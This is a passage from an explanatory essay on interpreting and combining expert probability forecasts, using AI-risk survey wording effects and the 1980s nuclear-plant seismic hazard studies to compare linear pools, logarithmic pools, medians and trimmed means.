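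0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) = −0.03466 + 0.05136 = 0.0167

and the same division gives about 180 faults.

Even then, the record could favor the wrong seismologist. If 10 percent is right, 145 faults should produce 14 or 15 quakes, but about 13 percent of the time they would produce 10 or fewer, few enough to favor 5 percent.

| Two forecasts | Points apart | Ratio of their odds | Bits | Evidence for the lower forecast if nothing happens | Events needed for 20 to 1 |
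|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.11 | about 600 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 145 to 180 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 9.9 | 111 | 6.8 | 1.11 | 8 to 30 |

Forecasters of global catastrophe have no such list of faults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if the questions had been independent, and one forecaster had answered 5 percent to every question and another 10 percent, the expected strength of the evidence for one forecaster over the other would have been about 2 to 1.

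### The same researchers, asked differently

Since outcomes can't settle the matter, it is worth checking whether people who answer 5 and people who answer 10 disagree at all. The three randomly assigned wordings in AI Impacts' 2023 survey give good reason to doubt it:

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
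| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The second wording describes a narrower cause than the first. If humans fail to control advanced AI and this leads to extinction, then AI advances have led to extinction, but AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping a terrorist design a virus. A coherent researcher therefore can't give the second question a higher probability than the first. If every researcher is coherent, the median for the whole field can't be higher either, yet the median for the second question was twice as high.

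Chance in the random assignment probably doesn't explain the gap. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in the incoherent direction less than one time in 200. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people in each group, had the same pattern. Its medians were 5 percent for AI advances and 10 percent for inability to control AI, and its means were 15.7 and 20.5 percent.

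One possible explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event included an extra condition. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have a similar effect, because it specifies how the catastrophe would come about.

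Respondents may also have taken the inability as given and answered "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is a catastrophe?" That probability can coherently be higher. Someone who thinks loss of control is 50 percent likely, and would lead to catastrophe 10 percent of the time, should answer 5 percent to the question as written, but would answer 10 percent if she read it as a conditional.

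Third, some researchers may blame humans rather than technology for such a failure. They might not count it as a catastrophe caused by "AI advances", in which case neither question would cover all the outcomes in the other.

No respondent saw more than one of the three wordings, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations or show that any individual was incoherent. A future survey could ask separately for the probability of losing control and for the probability of catastrophe if that happens. If the answers to AI Impacts' wording matched the second probability rather than the product of the two, the conditional reading would be the likely cause.

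Respondents prefer round numbers, so the medians exaggerate the effect of the wording. The means, 16.2 and 19.4 percent, are only about a third of a bit apart. Random assignment created the two groups, so the gap between the medians is not evidence of two schools of thought.

The same researchers were more inconsistent across two different questions. When they divided 100 percent among five outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, they gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad", a mean of only 9 percent. That figure should be at least as high as the 16.2 percent mean from the general question, because "extremely bad" is a broader category and the five-outcome question assumes that the technology arrives. In odds, the two means differ by a factor of 1.95, almost as much as 5 and 10 percent do. Perhaps the respondents lowered their figure for the worst outcome because they had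 to leave room for four others.

Questions about dates produce similar effects. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which such machines would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the probability that they would be feasible within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both versions concern the same beliefs, but Grace and colleagues report that the date with a 50 percent chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had found such an effect in all of its prediction questions. The paper averaged the results of the two versions because it was unclear which was more accurate, and AI Impacts has continued to do so.

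Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" had an even greater effect. The forecast probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reached 50 percent in 2047. For every occupation, it reached 50 percent in 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap of nearly 70 years. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about these examples may have made respondents more cautious. Also, only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

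### Rounding, "fifty-fifty" and one chance in X

Rounding can create most of a gap between 5 and 10 percent. If forecasters choose only between these two numbers, one who believes 7 percent will answer 5, and one who believes 8 percent will answer 10. Rounding then turns a 0.2-bit difference in their beliefs into a 1.08-bit difference in their answers.

Precise numbers can still carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) tested this with forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts into the few verbal categories that analysts commonly use, such as "likely" and "very unlikely", made them less accurate. But the tournament's forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they found out what happened, and nobody has had that kind of practice at telling a 5 percent chance of extinction from a 10 percent one.

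Some respondents also answer 50 percent to mean that they have no idea, a habit the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described in the late 1990s. A few such answers can affect a survey's median as well as its mean. Suppose 90 researchers have an opinion, and 48 answer 5 percent or less while 42 answer 10 or more. The median is 5 percent. If ten others have no opinion and write 50, then 52 of the 100 answers are 10 or more, and the median is 10 percent.

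A survey can reduce this problem by offering "don't know" as an answer, or by asking everyone who writes 50 what they mean. For past surveys, an analyst can at least count the 50s and recalculate the median without them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers, so anyone can do this. Dropping every 50 also removes people who do think the probability is 50 percent, so the result is a lower limit on the median.

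The response format can affect estimates far more than rounding does. During its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten known probabilities. These ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI median is 600,000 times smaller than 2 percent, a change of about 19 bits.

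The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so it doesn't show which caused the fall. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may feel that a number in the millions is normal. A percentage scale could bias people in the other direction, because whole numbers from 1 to 99 are the easiest to write and none is below 1 in 100. Testing these explanations would take at least two more groups, one answering in percentages after seeing the same rare events and one answering "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on 5.

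It isn't clear how much of this applies to experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' training with numbers may partly protect them. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which makes it less likely that a few examples would drastically reduce those answers. This is reasonable, but even a much weaker effect could matter. If changing the format moved experts' answers by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, it would still divide them by 600.

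The Forecasting Research Institute treats the problem as unsolved. Its call for suggestions, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes how people usually treat the probability of a very unlikely event as zero, but give the event too much weight when asked to think about it. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent. Both 5 and 10 percent fall outside that range.

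Some of the institute's researchers have since worked on a better way to measure format effects. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys. Participants answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, but with the formats reversed. If they had first given the probability that a quantity would pass some level, they later gave the level that matched a stated probability, and vice versa. This let the researchers compare one person's answers in both formats, which AI Impacts can't do because each of its respondents sees only one. The questions covered ordinary quantities, so someone would still have to repeat the exercise with rare disasters.

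### When a split is a real disagreement

A reader comparing two probabilities can start by converting both to odds and dividing the larger by the smaller. If the result is about 2 or less, and the figures come from different surveys or from people who answered different questions, the gap is within the noise. Changes in wording produced gaps of that size among the same researchers, and rounding can produce them among people who nearly agree.

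A gap of this size means more when the question and the format stay the same. If a forecaster moves from 5 to 10 percent on an unchanged question, she has probably become more worried, although her estimate may have risen only from 7 to 8 percent before rounding. If two engineers calculate 5 and 10 percent from failure records, the gap is also worth investigating, because they can compare their data and find where their calculations differ.

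The odds at 10 percent are 111 times the odds at 0.1 percent. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, but the response format might, as it did with the college graduates. Each forecaster should therefore restate her answer in the other format. If the one who said 0.1 percent accepts "one chance in a thousand", the one who said 10 percent accepts "one chance in ten", and neither wants to revise her number after seeing the other's, the disagreement is probably real.

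A reader can next ask each forecaster for the steps behind the number. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds an AI more capable than people, its makers then lose control of it, and they can't recover. A forecaster at 10 percent might give these steps probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 percent, each assuming that the previous one has happened. A forecaster at 5 percent might give them 63, 40 and 20 percent, and the two would describe the future in much the same way. A forecaster at 0.1 percent might give them 20, 10 and 5 percent. She expects that nobody will build such an AI, that its makers would keep control if someone did, and that they would almost certainly recover if they lost it.

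## Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) introduces the problem of combining forecasts with the example of a meteorologist who has to advise the governor of Florida on whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane. Three weather models that she trusts equally give a 10, 25 and 70 percent chance of a direct hit, and the governor wants one number. Averaging the three percentages gives 35 percent. Averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 31 percent. The four-point difference would hardly change the governor's decision, but when experts disagree about extinction, the two methods can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more.

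### Two kinds of opinion pool

In statistics, an opinion pool is any rule that combines several people's probabilities into a single probability. Examples include averaging the probabilities, taking their median, and multiplying them together.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the experts count equally, each weight is 1/n. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces this rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace.

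The logarithmic pool is the weighted mean of the log-odds:

log-odds(p) = w₁ × log-odds(p₁) + w₂ × log-odds(p₂) + … + wₙ × log-odds(pₙ)

For a yes-or-no event, averaging the log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. If two experts answer 5 and 10 percent, their odds are 1/19 and 1/9. The geometric mean is the square root of 1/171, or about 0.076, which corresponds to a probability of 7.1 percent. Averaging the two probabilities directly, known as linear pooling, gives 7.5 percent.

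For the divided panel (0.5, 1, 10, 25 and 60 percent), the log-odds are −5.29, −4.60, −2.20, −1.10 and +0.41. Their mean is −2.56, which corresponds to a probability of 7.2 percent. The linear pool of the same panel is 19.3 percent.

| Answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Agreed panel | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10%, 25% and 70% | 35% | 31% | 25% |
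| Divided panel | 19.3% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 3% | 25% |

The choice of rule matters only when the experts' probabilities are far apart. For two small probabilities, the linear pool is about 1.06 times the logarithmic pool if one probability is twice the other, 1.7 times if they differ by a factor of ten, and five times if they differ by a factor of a hundred. Someone combining 5 and 10 percent can use either rule, since the results differ by only 0.4 points, much less than the effect of rounding.

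### Scoring the two averages

One way to choose between the two rules is to decide how to score a forecast. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who gives probability p to a yes-or-no event gets 1 − 2(1 − p)² if it happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent gets 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 otherwise. Under the logarithmic score, she gets the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. With either score, she maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

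Neyman and Roughgarden imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. She hires experts, promises each a share of the score that expert's own forecast would earn, and submits one combined forecast. She wants the forecast that maximizes her worst-case profit. They prove that this forecast is the linear pool under the quadratic score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score. In both cases, she makes the same profit whether or not the event happens.

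With the divided panel and the logarithmic score, a forecast of 7.2 percent beats the experts' average score by 0.19 whether or not the catastrophe happens. A forecast of 19.3 percent beats it by 1.18 if the catastrophe happens but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, the 19.3 percent forecast beats the experts' average score by 0.10 in either case. The 7.2 percent forecast beats it by 0.16 if the catastrophe doesn't happen and falls short of it by 0.32 if it does.

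Neyman and Roughgarden point out that using the logarithmic score means judging probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 to be quite different, while using the quadratic score means judging them to be nearly the same. Averaging percentages suits counting expected deaths, and averaging log-odds suits weighing evidence.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

Suppose the five experts on the divided panel all learn of an accident that is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An analyst could pool their probabilities and then update the pooled figure, or let each expert update and then pool the new probabilities. The order shouldn't matter, since the experts and the evidence are the same. Statisticians call this requirement external Bayesianity.

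The logarithmic pool meets this condition. Updating adds the logarithm of 4 to every expert's log-odds, and therefore to their mean. The result is 23.7 percent whether we pool before or after updating.

With the linear pool, which averages probabilities, the result depends on whether the experts' probabilities are updated before or after pooling. Suppose new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 4. If the analyst pools first, she gets 19.3 percent, which the evidence raises to 48.9 percent. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 2.0, 3.9, 30.8, 57.1 and 85.7 percent, and the mean of these is 35.9 percent.

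| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Median | 30.8% | 30.8% |

Dietrich and List warn that such a gap leaves the result open to manipulation. Someone who controlled the accident report could withhold it until the analyst had calculated the average, and so raise the panel's final figure by 13 points.

The 13 points come from a hidden change in the experts' weights. Suppose the accident had an 80 percent chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The expert at 60 percent would have given the accident a probability of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent, and the expert at 0.5 percent would have given it only 20.3 percent. Averaging the probabilities first and then updating is the same as letting the experts update and then weighting each in proportion to the probability she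 had given the accident. The expert at 60 percent gets 35 percent of the weight, and the expert at 0.5 percent gets 13 percent. If the experts update first and the analyst takes a plain average, each keeps 20 percent.

This change of weights is sometimes correct. An analyst might treat the five experts as rival theories, exactly one of which is right, and start by giving each a 20 percent chance. If the accident happens, the theories that gave it a higher probability should get more weight, so 48.9 percent is the correct answer. She would be wrong to keep the weights equal after the accident. But most people who average a panel's answers don't think of the experts this way, and they keep the weights equal whenever they average.

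The median also passes this test when the number of experts is odd, because shared evidence doesn't change the order of their probabilities. It can fail when the number is even, because the median is then the average of the two middle probabilities, and averaging them before updating generally gives a different result from averaging them afterward.

### Splitting a catastrophe into causes

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which appears when a survey asks about more than two outcomes. With several outcomes, the analyst first takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome. She then multiplies all the results by a constant c so that they add up to 1:

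P(outcome) = c × P₁(outcome)^w₁ × P₂(outcome)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(outcome)^wₙ

Suppose two experts consider two causes of catastrophe, A and B, at most one of which can happen. The first gives 9 percent to A and 1 percent to B, and the second gives the reverse. Both put the total risk at 10 percent.

The geometric mean is √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for each cause and 0.90 for "no catastrophe". The three means add up to 0.96, and dividing each by 0.96 gives 3.125 percent for each cause and 93.75 percent for no catastrophe.

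| | Cause A | Cause B | Either cause | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 9% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Second expert | 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.125% | 3.125% | 6.25% | 93.75% |

The pooled risk is 6.25 percent, although both experts put the risk at 10 percent. If the analyst had asked only for the total probability of catastrophe, the logarithmic pool would have given 10 percent. Statisticians call this a failure of marginalization, the requirement that an event's pooled probability not depend on how finely the survey divides the outcomes. An analyst who wanted a lower total could get one by asking separately about causes on which the experts disagree.

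Pooling in steps doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer still depends on how the analyst arranges the questions. If she pools the total first and then the share due to each cause, she gets 5 percent for each, or 10 percent in total. If she instead pools the probability of A first and then the probability of B given that A doesn't happen, the total is 6.2 percent.

The lower figure can also be defended. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe two well-calibrated experts who consider three outcomes. One gives them probabilities of 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 percent, and the other gives them 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98 percent. Presumably one expert has found strong evidence against the first outcome and the other against the second. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should be nearly certain of the third outcome. The logarithmic pool gives it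 94.6 percent, while the linear pool gives it about 50 percent.

By the same reasoning, 6.25 percent would be sensible if each expert had found evidence against the cause to which she gave 1 percent. But she may have given that cause so little only because she has spent her career on the other one. A specialist in engineered viruses, for example, might give 9 percent to a pandemic and 1 percent to AI, and an AI researcher might do the reverse. Their disagreement would then be no reason to think humanity is safer than either of them believes.

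### Why no rule has all the good properties

The linear pool fails when new evidence arrives, and the logarithmic pool fails when a survey divides an event into causes. Mathematicians have found that any rule that avoids both failures has to use only one expert's probabilities.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and eventwise independence. Unanimity means that if all the experts give the same probabilities, the pool gives them too. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalization, so anyone who insists on marginalization and unanimity has to use a linear pool.

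The result is restrictive because each expert's weight must be the same for every event. Suppose an analyst uses a nuclear specialist's probability for nuclear catastrophe, an AI specialist's for AI catastrophe, and the average of the two specialists' probabilities for neither. The nuclear specialist gives 10 percent to nuclear catastrophe, 2 percent to AI catastrophe and 88 percent to neither. The AI specialist gives 1, 20 and 79 percent. The analyst ends up with 10, 20 and 83.5 percent, which add up to 113.5. She can rescale them to add up to 100, but then the pooled probability of AI catastrophe depends partly on the nuclear specialist's probability of nuclear catastrophe.

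Linear pools fail external Bayesianity whenever they give weight to at least two experts with different opinions, because new evidence changes the experts' relative weights. The only linear pools that satisfy it give one expert all the weight, and theorists call such a rule dictatorial. In 1984 the statistician Genest similarly showed that two intuitively appealing requirements together lead to a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions.

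Genest also proved in 1984 that logarithmic pools meet both external Bayesianity and unanimity. Versions whose weights vary with the experts' opinions in certain systematic ways also meet both. Further requirements leave only the logarithmic pools with fixed weights, but Dietrich and List consider those requirements technical and not compelling in themselves. The case for the logarithmic pool is therefore less complete than the case for the linear pool.

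Another attractive requirement is that events every expert considers independent should remain independent after pooling. The linear pool does not meet it. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a 10 percent chance, another gives each a 50 percent chance, and both consider the events independent. The experts then give 1 and 25 percent to both events happening. The linear pool gives 30 percent to each event and 13 percent to both, but if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 9 percent. An analyst who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that one event makes the other more likely, which neither expert believes.

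The logarithmic pool gives 25 percent to each event and 6.25 percent to both happening, so it passes this test. But Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that no logarithmic pool with more than one influential expert passes in every case. Dietrich and List doubt that this failure matters much, because two events can be independent in an expert's opinion by numerical accident. They would preserve independence only when it reflects the causal relationships between events.

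The choice therefore depends on what the pooled number is for. Genest and Zidek's classic 1986 review, *Combining Probability Distributions*, classified the methods rather than recommending one for every use. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure, in which the group's view on each question reflects its members' views on that question, but not as a way of finding the truth. For that purpose they prefer the logarithmic pool, provided the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each expert has private evidence, any kind of averaging can be the wrong approach.

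The theorem about linear pools doesn't apply to a survey that asks only whether there will be a catastrophe, because that question has only two outcomes. An analyst who will never need to divide the total risk by cause can use the logarithmic pool without running into the marginalization problem. If she will need to add up separate risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the linear pool is safer.

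### Zeros and very high answers

If one expert answers zero and none answers 100 percent, the logarithmic pool is zero, however many experts there are. This is because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, and averaging minus infinity with finite numbers gives minus infinity. If another expert answers 100 percent, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define the logarithmic pool only for experts who give every outcome some positive probability.

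Real surveys include answers of zero. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question about extinction ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at least about one in twenty respondents answered zero. The logarithmic pool of the raw answers is therefore zero, even though their mean was 16.2 percent.

Analysts can replace each zero with a small number, but the number they choose affects the result. Suppose the lowest expert on the divided panel had answered zero instead of 0.5 percent. Replacing that zero with one in a thousand gives a pooled probability of 5.3 percent, one in a million gives 1.4 percent, and one in a billion gives 0.35 percent. An expert who answers "zero" could mean any of these. The effect is smaller in a large survey. If 5 percent of respondents answer zero, replacing their answers with one in a million rather than one in a thousand divides the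 pooled odds by 1.4.

The linear pool can handle zeros. If the expert with the lowest answer on the divided panel changes it from 0.5 percent to one in a million, the pool falls only from 19.3 to 19.2 percent. But the linear pool is very sensitive to high answers. The expert at 60 percent contributes 12 of the 19.3 percentage points, so the pool would still be 12 percent if the other four all answered zero.

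High answers have a similar influence in AI Impacts' latest survey. For December 2024, the quartiles were about 1, 10 and 25 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The lowest three quarters of respondents can have contributed at most 9 points to that mean (0.25, 2.5 and 6.25 from each quarter in turn). The quarter who answered 25 percent or more must have contributed at least the other 9.3 points, about half of the mean.

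Neyman and Roughgarden think very low answers should often have the strong influence that the logarithmic pool gives them. When one expert answers 0.1 percent and another 50 percent, the linear pool is about 25 percent and the logarithmic pool is about 3 percent. A well-calibrated expert would need very strong evidence to answer 0.1 percent, while an answer of 50 percent might reflect no evidence in either direction. They therefore find it reasonable for the combined forecast to stay close to the confident expert's answer.

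Their argument assumes calibration, which nobody can check for extinction. Someone could answer 0.1 percent after long study or because the idea sounds like science fiction. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates showed that the very small probabilities people give also depend heavily on the response format. The logarithmic pool gives the most influence to the part of the scale where answers are least stable. This seems a good reason not to rely on the pool alone for surveys of people with no record of forecasting rare events.

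### How one expert raised the earthquake risk

American engineers discovered in the 1980s how much the treatment of extreme answers can matter. Nuclear regulators need to know how often an earthquake will shake a power plant harder than its designers allowed for. Large earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare for the records to give a reliable estimate, so two organisations asked experts.

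The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 sites with nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore questioned its experts one at a time and combined their answers. One group estimated where earthquakes would start and how often, and another estimated how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a rival study covering most of the same sites. EPRI organised its earthquake experts into teams and used a weighted combination of three models of ground shaking, chosen after a workshop. Both organisations published their results in 1989.

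Each study produced hazard curves, which show the estimated yearly frequency of shaking above each level. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most eastern sites, while their median curves differed much less. Regulators had two sets of official-looking numbers with different implications for policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain the difference.

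One of Livermore's experts on ground shaking was part of the explanation. He is identified in the documents only as attenuation expert 5 (attenuation is the weakening of seismic waves as they travel). In 1992 the US Department of Energy (DOE) reported that his input could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results, especially at sites on rock. Critics questioned how he had built a model for the eastern states from western data, and how well it fitted the strong shaking recorded in the east.

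When Livermore later revised its work, expert 5 changed his model. In a preliminary revision for the Savannah River nuclear site, the mean hazard was significantly lower than before, partly because other experts had narrowed their ranges for how often earthquakes occur and the ground-motion experts had dealt more explicitly with random variation. But DOE judged that the original results gave a better idea of the revised mean when expert 5 was left out.

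DOE thought EPRI's lower mean might be less reliable too, because EPRI used only three models of ground shaking and so might have understated the uncertainty. DOE considered the two median curves the most stable results and advised against using the mean curves directly. Instead, it calculated a "pseudo-mean" with correction factors of 1.80 for low and moderate hazard and 1.65 for high hazard, both derived from the Livermore results without expert 5.

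Suppose, for example, that four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 percent of it. The logarithmic pool is about 1 in 40,000, and the median is 1 in 100,000. If the fifth expert had instead answered 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been about 1 in 125,000, close to the other four estimates.

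The sponsors of both studies, together with DOE, set up a committee of seven under the physicist Robert Budnitz to recommend a better method. The committee decided not to work out which study was correct, and concluded that the main difficulties lay in how analysts gathered and combined opinions rather than in earth science. It warned that equal weighting can let one indefensibly high answer outweigh all the others, producing a result that nobody, including the expert who gave that answer, thinks is representative of the field.

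### The committee's remedy

Budnitz and colleagues set conditions for giving experts equal weight. The experts should be equally credible. They should either work from entirely separate data and models, which is almost impossible, or depend on one another's sources to the same degree. They should also be an unbiased sample of the wider field.

Because the panel should be a representative sample, an outlier's weight can be reduced without declaring him wrong. The committee describes an earlier study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, he would ordinarily get a weight of one fifth. But if he agreed that only one specialist in a hundred shared his view, a weight of one hundredth would better represent the profession. In the invented example, reducing the fifth expert's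 weight to one hundredth and dividing the rest equally among the others changes the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

This argument applies to small panels and to newspaper articles that list estimates from a few famous people. It is much weaker against a mass survey. When more than a thousand AI researchers answer and a quarter of them give 25 percent or more, one unlucky choice of panelist can't explain the high answers. Response bias is still possible, but an analyst can't detect it from how high the answers are.

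The committee defined an outlier as an expert who gives an unusual number and can't support his position with solid data or reasoning, in the judgement of the other panelists and the person running the study. It therefore recommended a good deal of discussion before anyone calculates an average. Panelists first evaluate all the competing models and give their own estimates. They then estimate what the whole profession would believe if everyone had seen the same material and taken part in the same discussions. At this stage, an expert can say that his own estimate is higher than most of his colleagues would accept.

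The person running the study, called the technical facilitator/integrator by the committee, doesn't have to use a formula. Suppose two experts disagree because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other finds it irrelevant. The facilitator might conclude that the evidence is probably irrelevant to low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed for moderate ones, and draw a combined curve that reflects this. She then shows the curve to both experts, listens to their objections and publishes her reasons. The committee still prefers explicit weights where feasible, partly because experts are less likely to defend an extreme view when they have to attach a number to it.

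The facilitator's own opinions could influence the result, so the committee calls for independent review during the study as well as at the end. A National Academies panel thought its most important message was that choosing experts carefully and facilitating their discussions skillfully can improve this kind of study. The former rivals later worked together. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, EPRI, DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent four years on a joint model of earthquake sources, which replaced the ones in use since the late 1980s.

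### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The committee's work did not settle whether to use the mean or the median hazard. The case for the mean comes from the rules of probability. If a regulator thinks each of five experts has a 20 percent chance of being right, her own probability of dangerous shaking has to be the mean of their five figures. In the invented example, the mean is 1 in 4,800, which four of the experts consider far too high. But a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 is serious for anyone responsible for a reactor.

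The median can't represent that concern. It would stay at 1 in 100,000 even if a second expert agreed with the fifth, because the other three would still be a majority. A regulator who used the median would plan for 1 in 100,000 even if she thought there was a 40 percent chance that the true figure was a hundred times higher.

The mean's critics showed in the Livermore case that expert 5 had too much weight. Someone who thinks expert 5 has a 1 percent chance of being right should still calculate a mean, but give him a weight of 1 percent. The median is attractive when people can't agree on such weights, because it is much harder for one expert to distort. But it ignores how bad things would be if the minority were right, and the medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total.

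The trimmed mean is a compromise in which the analyst removes the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. On the divided panel, removing the lowest and highest answers leaves 1, 10 and 25 percent. Their mean is 12 percent, which is between the median of 10 percent and the full mean of 19.3 percent. In the earthquake example, the trimmed mean is 1 in 100,000.

An analyst can also trim log-odds before averaging them. For the divided panel, this gives 6.7 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for all five experts. Trimming both averages narrows the gap between the average of probabilities and the average of log-odds from a factor of 2.7 to 1.8. It also solves the problem of a single zero, because the analyst discards it. In a survey where one respondent in twenty answers zero, she would have to discard at least the lowest twentieth of the answers.

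Trimmed means share some of the faults of the rules they are meant to improve. A trimmed mean of log-odds is consistent under shared evidence, because updating leaves the experts in the same order and the analyst discards the same people. A trimmed mean of probabilities can change depending on whether pooling or updating comes first. When the divided panel receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, it is 35.3 percent if the analyst pools first and 30.6 percent if the experts update first. Neither version reliably gives figures that add up across causes, because the experts who give the highest and lowest answers on AI may not be the ones who do so on pandemics. With three experts, removing the top and bottom answers leaves only the median, so the trimmed mean has all the median's inconsistencies.

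In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), Arthur Carvalho and Kate Larson propose a gentler alternative, in which distant opinions lose influence but still count. The method works as if each expert repeatedly replaced her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, giving more weight to opinions closer to her own. They prove that the opinions always converge. In their example, three experts answer 90, 5 and 20 percent. The first expert initially gives her own view 97.5 percent of the weight, so she moves only to 88 percent in the first round. The group eventually settles at 31.75 percent, whereas a plain mean would give 38.3 percent and trimming one answer from each end would give 20 percent.

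Carvalho and Larson's rule gives less weight to the expert at 90 percent because her estimate is far from the other two, and trimming removes it for the same reason. Neither method accounts for why she disagrees. If she has seen a test result that the others haven't, the analyst has discounted the best-informed person on the panel. The seismic committee's method would let her present the result before anyone reduced her weight.

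Trimming also lowers the average in most surveys about catastrophe, because most answers are near zero and a few are much higher. On the divided panel, the lowest answer is less than 10 points below the median and the highest is 50 points above it. Removing one answer from each end cuts the mean by more than a third. Anyone publishing a trimmed mean should therefore decide how much to trim before seeing the answers, and publish the untrimmed mean beside it.

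## Combining the experts' evidence instead of averaging their answers

The linear pool, the logarithmic pool, the median and the trimmed mean all produce a number between the lowest answer and the highest, but sometimes the right number lies outside that range. Suppose 1 percent of old dams of a certain type fail within a decade, and two engineers inspect one of them. One finds a crack in the wall, and the other finds that the ground beneath it is soft. Neither knows what the other found, and each puts the chance of failure at 10 percent. Anyone who had read both reports would put the chance above 10 percent, because she would have two reasons to worry.

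An analyst can therefore ask instead what one person would believe if she had all the experts' information. The answer depends on how much of that information the experts have in common, which the analyst can't tell from their percentages alone.

### Treating each answer as evidence

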